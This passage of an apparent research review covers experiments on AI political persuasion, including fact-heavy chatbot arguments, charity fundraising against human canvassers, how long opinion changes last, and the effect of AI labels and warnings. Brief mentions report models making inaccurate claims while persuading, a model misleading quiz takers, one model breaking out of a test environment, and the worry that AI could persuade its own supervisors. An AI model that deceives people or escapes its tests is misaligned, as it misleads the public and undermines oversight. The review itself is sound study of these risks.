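for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the claim count, or about 2.6 points per doubling. On that curve, one more claim adds about 0.3 points when a conversation already has 12 claims, but only about 0.1 when it has 37. The 2025 figure was therefore about right for a conversation of a dozen claims and far too high for the longest ones.

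However, the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6 per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many, which should have put it about 3.5 points ahead on the logarithmic curve, but it was no more persuasive.

The researchers' own model gives slight evidence of the same thing. They compared people and AI at equal numbers of claims. Without the limited AI, people were 0.9 points less persuasive, which is indistinguishable from zero. With it included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. The debaters may have made each claim more persuasive by choosing better ones or explaining them properly. The limited AI had to make a claim roughly every 27 words, about twice the rate of the ordinary AI, which left little room to explain why a fact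 mattered.

The limit also made replies both shorter and slower. Shorter replies contain fewer facts, but a wait of a minute and a half could also reduce persuasion, for example by boring listeners or breaking their train of thought. Listeners' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they learned fell most, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by 6 or 7 points, although they found the partner more human-like. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the larger drops as evidence that information matters most. That is probably right, but adding one group with long, slow replies and another with short, immediate replies would have settled the question.

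### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, the canvassers' task was much closer to their own job. AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm, supplied 18 canvassers to compete against an AI at raising money for Save the Children. The firm's team had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to explain how individual donations lead to measurable results, one of the strategies that had worked in the April 2026 experiments on petitions. After a conversation that typically took ten minutes, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

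AI raised 14.7p more per listener than the canvassers did (14.7 percentage points of the bonus). Measured against the control group, AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', which implies that a canvasser's conversation raised no more than about 7p. These figures come from the November revision. The June version put the lead at 10.8p, with AI adding 17.2p and the canvassers 6.4p, and accounts written that month, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, use the older figure.

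The gain from AI is also much larger than in the April 2026 experiments, where a persuasive conversation raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus. The comparison is loose because those conversations were mainly meant to get signatures, the causes differed and some bonuses were bigger. Still, a newer model with a single well-chosen goal could evidently raise more than a few pence.

It is less clear how AI persuaded people to donate. Listeners answered questions about seven ways a conversation might lead to a donation, including emotion, guilt about doing nothing and help with planning. They rated AI above the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. They also found AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. People tend to rate everything about a good conversation highly, so it's impossible to tell from these ratings which of the seven mattered.

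Listeners were deciding what to do with £1 they had just been given, whereas AppcoUK's donors had given an average of £36.50 each of their own money. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time, at £140 an hour, cost about £23. A good street canvasser may be skilled mainly at stopping busy strangers and asking for their bank account numbers, and the experiment required neither.

### How much depends on typing

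The most serious limit on the conclusion, which the new title acknowledges, is that the conversations were in writing. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People ordinarily speak at about 150 words a minute, and a spoken AI would have to slow down to a similar pace to be understood. A spoken conversation would therefore remove much of the advantage that the limited-AI test points to, and would let the debaters use the skill they train.

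Hackenburg and colleagues expect a change of medium to matter less. They cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. However, those studies did not compare people with AI or test what happens when both have to talk at the same speed.

The experiment also put people at a disadvantage by not letting them paste text into the chat. The debaters had done hours of research but had to retype every fact for each listener. A campaign volunteer who texts voters could keep a file of prepared answers, or edit replies drafted by an AI. Either would let the volunteer make more claims per minute. So the results compare AI with people working unaided, while many campaigns will in practice choose between AI alone and a person who uses it.

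AI's lead in text is still real. A campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down to be fair to debaters, and much political argument already happens in text messages and online forums.

The listeners were also talking to strangers. People have reasons to trust a friend who is a nurse on assisted dying that a debater on Prolific cannot give them in 14 minutes. AI could also benefit from relationships if people come to rely on a familiar chatbot, but one-off conversations about different issues measure neither effect. They also give listeners little chance to discover that a persuader is misleading them, as the quiz takers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A follow-up survey in September 2026 examined how long the changes of opinion lasted.

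Each listener heard only one side, as in 2025, although Hackenburg and colleagues write about "contests of persuasion". The experiments therefore do not show who would win if an AI and a debater argued against each other in front of the same person.

### Who gains if skilled persuasion becomes cheap

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, concluded from the June results that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society". Hackenburg and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they also describe ways persuasive AI could spread influence more widely.

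They see two routes to concentration. The more obvious one is unequal access, since governments, large companies and rich campaigns may get the best systems first and use them most. The other would exist even if everyone had access, because the companies that build the models decide which positions the models will argue for. If every leading model would argue for a higher pension age and none would argue against it, opponents would have to rely on human advocates. Based on these experiments, their persuasive effect would then be 4 to 8 points smaller per conversation, depending on how good their advocates were.

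Cheap persuasion could also help people who cannot afford skilled advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues mention small charities, grassroots activists, public defenders and people who represent themselves in court. A group whose volunteers are as persuasive as the random laypeople would gain 8.2 points per conversation by switching to AI, while a rival that already employs elite debaters would gain only 4.6, so the gap in persuasiveness between them would disappear if both switched.

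If a leading AI company refused to serve one side, the effect would depend a good deal on whether that side had other models to use. In 2025 the best freely downloadable models moved opinion by 8 to 10 points, about as much as the elite debaters did a year later. Comparisons between experiments are rough, but they suggest that a refusal would reduce that side's advantage while leaving it still able to persuade people.

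Even with equal access to models, rich campaigns could have more influence because they can buy more of people's attention. Once anyone can use an AI that persuades better than a debating champion, the main difficulty is getting people to spend 14 minutes talking to it. The researchers note that AI may be unable to reach the people it is meant to persuade, and that the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

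They also suggest that fact-heavy persuasion could leave citizens better informed. The psychologist Tom Stafford had made a stronger version of this argument about the 2025 studies in *Language models are persuasive*. He called it "good news for human rationality" that models succeed through evidence and argument, since it means that people respond to reasons. The 2026 results support his account of how models persuade, since the link between claims and persuasion held for human persuaders too. But this is good news only if the facts are true, and listeners in these experiments were very poor at noticing when they were not.

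## How long the effects last: one month to ten months

Researchers measured nearly all of these effects within minutes of a conversation ending, but a campaign needs opinions to stay changed until people vote. The institute's researchers have followed up with their participants twice, one month after the first conversation experiment of 2024–25 and five to ten months after the contests between AI and human persuaders. Most of the effect had disappeared both times.

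### How a follow-up works, and who comes back

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains later. If the effect was 10 points on the day and 4 points a month later, durability is 40%. To measure it, researchers ask the same people the same questions again and subtract the control group's average from the persuasion group's. The control group is even more important over months than over a nine-minute chat, because news can change everyone's opinion in the meantime.

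Some people never answer the second survey, and this can distort the result. Suppose a persuasion group has 100 people. The conversation moves 50 of them by 20 points and the other 50 not at all, so the average effect is 10 points. A month later, each person who moved has kept half of the change, so the true effect is 5 points and durability is 50%. But if everyone who moved answers the second survey and only half of the others do, the average change among those 75 people is (50 × 10) / 75 = 6.7 points. Comparing 6.7 with the original 10 overstates durability as 67%.

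The remedy is to recalculate the immediate effect for the same 75 people. This gives 13.3 points, and 6.7 / 13.3 is again 50%. The institute's researchers did this in both follow-ups. It works in the example because everyone whose opinion changed kept the same share of the change. If people whose opinions had reverted were also less likely to return for the follow-up, perhaps because they had lost interest in the subject, the estimate would still be too high.

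### One month after talking to GPT-4o

The one-month follow-up covered Study 1 of the 2025 paper. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to measure the durability of GPT-4o's conversations and of its 200-word messages. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Persuasion by GPT-4o | Immediately | One month later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation (10 issues) | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
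| Second conversation (697 issues) | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Written message (10 issues) | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

The shares are approximate. Dividing the ends of each later interval by the immediate effect gives a rough range of 24% to 48% for the first conversation and 32% to 51% for the second, so a round figure of 40% is consistent with both.

Judging from the regression tables, the results include about 7,060 people for the first conversation and its written messages, and about 19,070 for the second. Those 19,070 are two thirds of the roughly 28,600 people who had completed the second conversation. In the first, about 5,500 of the 8,200 people who had talked to GPT-4o or read its message came back, also two thirds.

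The other third of the participants did not answer. Durability for the second conversation would fall from 42% to 28% if they had all lost the whole effect, and rise to 61% if they had all kept it. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing answers could change the estimate substantially. The paper's tables on drop-out cover only the original sessions, so they do not show whether the persuasion and control groups returned at the same rate.

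After a month, the advantage of a conversation over a message had almost vanished, having shrunk by 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2) from an initial 2.9. A campaign that wanted to influence opinions a month later might therefore have done about as well with a short message, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a lasting difference of a point. This may be because people forget most of the additional facts they hear in a conversation, but the researchers did not test what participants remembered.

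Two features of the survey that a real campaign would lack may also have affected how long the effects lasted. After the second rating, participants saw how far their answer had moved and explained the change in their own words, which may have reinforced the new opinion. They then read a debrief that said the AI had been designed to argue persuasively and encouraged anyone whose views had changed to think about why, which may have undone some of the effect.

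### Five to ten months after the contests with people

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back all the listeners from their contests between AI and human persuaders. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated their issues again. They did so a median of ten months after the experiments with laypeople and debaters, and five months after the one with canvassers. Between 40% and 69% of the original listeners returned, depending on how many had taken part in both the opinion experiments and the fundraising one.

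| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The evidence for AI's remaining lead is stronger than the evidence for its remaining effect, whose interval starts just above zero. This is because only the effect depends on the control group, which supplied about 1,550 of the 11,500 conversations in the first two experiments.

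These figures don't show that AI persuasion fades more slowly than human persuasion. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, 1.0 point would remain, which is well inside their interval. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, but they found no sign that it did. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions changed without much thought tend to change back.

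People who had talked to AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates, and AI still had a lead when the researchers accounted for differences in who came back. These checks support the comparison between AI and people, but they give less support to the 1.9-point figure, which also depends on who returned from the control group.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up. They reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments and changed only the outcome variable, so they had little room to pick a flattering analysis. But they had not publicly committed to a date or a sample size, and an effect this close to the limit of what the study could detect needs to be replicated.

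About four and a half months after their conversation, listeners in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again give any of it to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so at least about two thirds of the lead had gone. It may have disappeared completely, or it may have faded at the rate seen for opinions, which would leave 14% of it, or about 2p.

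Fading matters less for actions that people complete on the day. Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind. A change of opinion about the pension age has a practical effect only if it lasts until the person votes or acts on it in some other way.

### The loss seems to slow down

The two follow-ups together give a rough idea of how the effect fades. Suppose that 40% of it survives each month. After two months 16% would be left, after three 6.4%, and after ten

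0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If the effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate, an initial effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The measured share remaining was 14%, more than a thousand times the predicted share, which suggests that the loss slows after the first month.

If 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten, the share that survives each month in between is

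(0.14 / 0.40)^(1/9) ≈ 0.89.

On these figures, the effect shrinks by 60% in the first month and then by about 11% of what remains in each later month. This may be because most of the immediate effect depends on arguments that are fresh in the mind and soon forgotten, while a smaller part is a real change of view that lasts much longer.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the two follow-ups belonged to separate experiments. The 2025 figures come from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with eight different prompts. The 2026 figures come from six mostly newer models, all with the information prompt, in longer conversations about ten other policy positions. The listeners also differed, and some of them returned after five months instead of ten.

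If the effect in the 2026 experiments faded at a constant rate, 82% of it would have to survive each month to leave 14% after ten months. Using the bottom of AI's interval, 0.4 points, lowers this to about 71%. If everyone had returned after only five months, the 14% would still require about 68%. All of these are far above the 36% and 42% that remained after one month for GPT-4o. Some slowing is therefore likely, but the estimate of an 11% monthly loss could be badly wrong. Surveying random parts of one sample after a week, a month, three months and ten months would give a proper curve.

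### Conspiracy beliefs changed for longer

The best-known evidence that conversations with AI can have lasting effects comes from outside the institute. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it, using evidence tailored to each person's version. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. (The 20% is a share of the initial belief, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end at 64.)

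The paper later needed correcting. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published screening rules differed from those used in the analysis. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers said that a reanalysis upheld their findings. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, and the headline results are the same. The evidence on durability is much thinner than the total sample suggests, because only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people after the correction, included follow-ups, at ten days and two months.

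Even so, the contrast with the political experiments is large, and there are several plausible reasons for it. A conspiracy theory is a factual claim, and someone who has seen its main evidence refuted may find it hard to believe again. A view on the pension age also depends on values and on weighing costs against benefits, so winning the argument about one fact may not settle it. People may also hear different things afterwards. Most news coverage doesn't claim that the moon landings were faked, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to support net zero will soon hear arguments against it. GPT-4 Turbo was also arguing against beliefs that are mostly false, while the models in the political experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

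These explanations are untested, and the experiments differed in country and model as well as subject. The conspiracy result shows that a short conversation with AI can have a lasting effect, but how long that effect lasted is not a reliable estimate for opinions on policy.

### Politeness, and the word "durable"

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers cannot easily explain effects that last for months. The argument is convincing for the part of the effect that lasted, especially AI's remaining lead over human persuaders.

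But 11 of the 12.9 points had disappeared by September 2026, and a follow-up can't show whether those points were real changes of opinion. Some probably were, and people later forgot or reconsidered them. Others may have been politeness.

The 2025 paper says its one-month results demonstrate "durable changes in attitudes". The effect was still clearly above zero after a month, but most of it had gone, and many readers would take "durable" to mean that most of it lasted. The 2026 paper more carefully says that the effects "decayed substantially". "Partly lasting" would describe both sets of results better. It is striking, though, that one 14-minute text conversation with a stranger still had a measurable effect after months of other news and arguments.

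### Talking to the same persuader again

Each follow-up measured the lasting effect of a conversation that was not repeated in the experiment. Many people use chatbots every week, so the effect of continued persuasion may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a subject for future research. Their participants could return for several sessions, but within each experiment every session covered a new issue.

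Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any accumulated effect survives until the next one a month later. The effect just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

Just before each new conversation, the total would be about 6.7. If the loss slows over time, as the two follow-ups suggest, the total would be higher.

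That assumes the fifth conversation persuades as well as the first, which is doubtful. The model would have fewer new facts to offer, and people already close to 100 on the scale have little room to move. People may also learn to distrust a persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's influence on quiz takers declined over ten questions, but human persuaders' influence did not. But a reminder might need to add very little if it only has to stop people forgetting what they already accepted.

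A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, three or six openly persuasive conversations about the same policy, then survey everyone months after their last conversation. Velez's eight-week field experiment comes closest, but it tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use.

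## Labels, warnings and other safeguards

Several teams outside the institute have tested whether a short label or warning shown beforehand can protect people from AI persuasion. So far, telling readers that an AI wrote a political message has not measurably changed how much it persuades them. Warnings about a model's motives or political slant weaken the persuasive effect, but much of it remains.

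### An AI label on a written message

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that publish AI-generated content to label it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI notes that two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar rules, but neither passed.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI labels in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an "expert AI model", that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

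Support rose 9.74 points on average between the first and second ratings. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the change. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference is not statistically significant. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

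The label's wording may explain part of the result. Participants read that the model was an expert "trained in U.S. policy", which recommends the model as well as labelling it. Gallegos and colleagues accept that a plainer or more sceptical label might work differently. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2024.

Earlier research on labels had mixed results. The review by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when labels attributed them to AI rather than a human. But people's judgments of how persuasive an argument is are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

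Labels work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference makes sense, because an image of an event is not evidence that it happened if AI made the image, while a argument about a policy's cost depends on whether the figure it cites is correct, regardless of who wrote it.

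### A warning that the model may be trying to persuade

Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short lesson instead. (Rand was also an author of the institute's 2025 study.) Before the conversation, randomly chosen participants read a paragraph saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present evidence selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The control group read no warning.

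In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.81 points (0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced its influence by 3.23 points, though the interval just includes zero. Another group in that experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, which reduced its influence by 3.50 points, hardly more than the general warning did.

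Orchinik and Rand combine the experiments and estimate that warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (37% to 59%), an average of the percentage reductions in 32 comparisons. The results in points suggest a reduction of only about a quarter, since warnings reduced opinion change by 2.06 points on average and opinions in the control groups moved by 8.42. The two averages weight the studies and topics differently, and the 8.42 is very imprecise (0.50 to 16.34), so neither ratio is definitive. The warnings clearly helped, but they may have reduced opinion change by less than half.

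The true reduction could also be larger. The model nearly always argued against the participant's initial view, so the usual drift of careless first answers towards the middle, which no warning can prevent, would count as persuasion. If a measured change of 8 points includes 2 points of drift, a warning that removes 4 points has cut the measured change by half but the actual persuasion by two thirds.

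The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI (a fall of 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, interval −2.35 to 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this to suggest that the warning protects people from political persuasion without making them suspicious of AI in general. They did not test whether warned people also resist true and useful information from a model.

The experiment also does not show how long the protection lasts, since participants read the warning just before the conversation. The institute's 2025 studies give some reason to doubt that it lasts, because GPT-4o's effect held steady even when most participants had already been debriefed in an earlier study. That comparison is not randomised, and people may barely have read the debrief, but it suggests that having previously learned about AI persuasion is not enough to protect people.

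A longer lesson might have a more lasting effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, which made them less susceptible to AI persuasion. The exercise also improved their AI literacy, but neither that improvement nor a change in trust accounted for the protection, so it is still unclear why it worked.

### A warning that the model is biased against you

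In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied persuasion towards an expert consensus. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had three turns to talk them out of it and was told not to invent evidence.

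Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen and a quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The others read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of these also read facts about Sam Altman's politics and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could make him look like an opponent to both Democrats and Republicans without saying anything false.

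Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with no warning, by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 with the longer one. The shorter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4% fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the longer warning.

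People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more. They were also slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general afterwards, and less willing to have one challenge their views again. This protection is awkward because the model's arguments were meant to correct mistaken beliefs, and the warning helped people keep them. A politician could use the same message to encourage supporters to ignore accurate answers from a chatbot.

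Many politicians already make such accusations; President Trump, for instance, has often called AI "woke". DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that experiments run before AI became a partisan subject may overstate how persuasive it will be afterwards.

### Why a label and a warning might work differently

The table shows the results on a common scale. The percentages for the AI label and the general bias warning are rough calculations from the published effects. The effects for the bias warning come from the preprint of the bias experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

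| What people read beforehand | Change in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote this | +1% (−18% to +20%) |
| AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | −2% (−17% to +12%) |
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | −46% (−58% to −33%) |
| This AI's training data favours the other party | −23% (−35% to −9%) |
| The same, with its maker's political ties | −28% (−40% to −16%) |

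An AI label identifies the author but gives no reason to doubt the argument. The general bias warning mentions a possible fault, but people can't tell whether it affects their conversation or in which direction. The three messages that worked all give people a reason to be on guard, either that someone may be using the model to manipulate them or that it leans towards their opponents. Psychologists have long argued that people resist persuasion more once they recognise the attempt.

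Intent alone cannot explain the results, since the shorter partisan warning said the bias might be inadvertent. The experiments also differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion. One used written messages while the others used conversations, and one concerned economic facts while the others concerned opinions. A simple and useful experiment would compare all five texts by placing each one before the same conversation.

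If this explanation is right, a notice that names the campaign behind a chatbot should protect people better than an "AI-generated" label, because it tells them who wants to persuade them. Nobody seems to have tested this with a campaign chatbot.

### Safeguards that open models escape

People running a covert campaign have no reason to display a warning. A company that runs a chatbot can show notices, refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. It cannot do any of this when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

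That limitation matters because, as the AI Security Institute stresses, its researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as much larger commercial ones. Their method used a reward model on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could in principle have blocked it. But OpenAI could not have stopped someone from giving an open model the information prompt.

Safeguards at the leading companies still have some value. In spring 2025 the best commercial model, with the best prompt, moved opinion by more than 15 points, while the improved small model moved it by about 9. Denying a malicious campaign access to the best models would therefore have reduced its effect by roughly 6 points per conversation. To address the remaining 9 points, a government needs measures that work whichever model a campaign uses, such as public education, rules for campaigns, and action by the social networks and messaging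 services that carry the conversations.

### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards before releasing a model or developing it further. OpenAI's (2023) draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, set such thresholds for persuasion and other abilities. The highest level, Critical, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The next level down described a model roughly as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

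The institute's results fall far short of the Critical level. Even in the 2026 contests, AI failed to win over about half of the people who initially opposed a policy, although they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the institute released its conversation experiments. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

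Persuasion meets some of these criteria better than others. The institute has shown that it is measurable, and an AI that out-argues debating champions in text at almost no cost is arguably new. It is harder to establish severity from changes of opinion in a survey. Most of those changes fade within months, so they are not irremediable, but if they affected an election held the next day, its result might be.

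OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and includes election interference in the definition. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may be a better safeguard than testing beforehand. The framework's passages on manipulation cite none of the institute's experiments.

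In August 2026, after one of its models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers security, monitoring and alignment, but does not mention persuasion. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework as the one in force.

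Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold is aimed at models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company's large experiment on beliefs, petitions and donations is part of the same line of work.

### A threshold, or rules about use?

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that OpenAI should have kept persuasion at least as a research category. thezvi's reasons were that a developer has to track a danger long before it becomes a problem, and that society has no good response to a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Laws on campaigning would not help against one of the institute's own worries, that an AI system could persuade the people meant to supervise it.

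Open models are another reason for testing before release. A company can monitor a model on its own servers and withdraw it if people misuse it. The developer of a downloadable model can only act before publishing it, so the later monitoring that OpenAI prefers could not replace testing for these models.

One argument against a threshold is that it is hard to choose. If a developer withheld any model that moved opinion by more than 15 points, the outcome would depend on the issue, the participants and the instructions used in the test. GPT-4.5 would have stayed within that limit with most prompts but exceeded it with the information prompt. Grok 4's effect on a single issue fell by nearly 7 points between two experiments three months apart. People can also make a model more persuasive after its release by changing the prompt.

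Testing would be expensive too, because detecting differences in how persuasive models are takes thousands of paid participants. Having models persuade each other would be much cheaper, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* cautions that such tests do not directly reflect how susceptible people are.

A more basic objection is that persuading is hard to separate from explaining. In the experiments, telling a model to give people facts changed opinions more than any other instruction. A developer that trained away a model's ability to persuade would also make it worse at teaching and at correcting false beliefs. Rules about use can instead target deception, hidden sponsors or foreign interference, and election law can apply to a campaign whichever model it uses. These rules are weakest against people who operate abroad or in secret, who are also the most likely to ignore a company's terms of service.

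The evidence supports regular measurement better than it supports any particular threshold. The AI Security Institute asks for monitoring of persuasion in future models, robust standards for evaluating them, and openness about how companies train them. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, also argue for continuous monitoring, so that the public can understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it. A developer could publish the persuasive effect and accuracy of each major model, measured with the same prompts and issues each time, without first deciding what number is too high. That would have revealed jumps like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

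## Estimating the effect on elections from survey results

How much effort these safeguards deserve depends partly on how many votes persuasive AI could change. A 10-point effect in a survey does not show how many, and there is reason for caution because ordinary campaigns have long looked more persuasive in experiments with paid participants than in real elections.

### What human campaigns achieve

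The American political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, averaged the results of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which gave ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all earlier work, and the average effect was again zero.

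They found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable people. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect tended to fade.

The first exception matters for AI because it depends on testing, and a campaign with a chatbot could run many tests for little money. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early field experiments to learn which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing whom to target from polls, experience and intuition.

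During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Later *Errata* correct eight numbers in the study but none of its conclusions. In Yale University's summary, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock said that small effects could still decide a close election. In a field experiment rather than a survey, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital advertisements more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

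### Chatbots arguing for candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on three real contests: Kamala Harris against Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Participants placed themselves between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. They then talked with a model that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and answered again. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

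The table compares people who talked to one candidate's model with people who talked to the other's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for models with the standard instructions.

| Contest | Total participants | Gap in preference (95% interval) | Gap in each candidate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
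| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps are between two groups whose persuaders argued for opposite sides, whereas the institute's 9.4-point average on policies compares persuasion with a neutral chat. The figures are therefore not comparable. If the two persuaders were equally effective, each moved preferences by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

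The study also compared Americans' voting intentions before and after the conversation. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the American effect was a couple of points, which is not huge but is bigger than the effect of advertisements. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the effect was weaker but still present more than a month later.

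Facts made the models more persuasive here too. When Lin and colleagues told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. But in all three countries, models arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without meaning to, simply because the model has fewer true facts to draw on that help its side.

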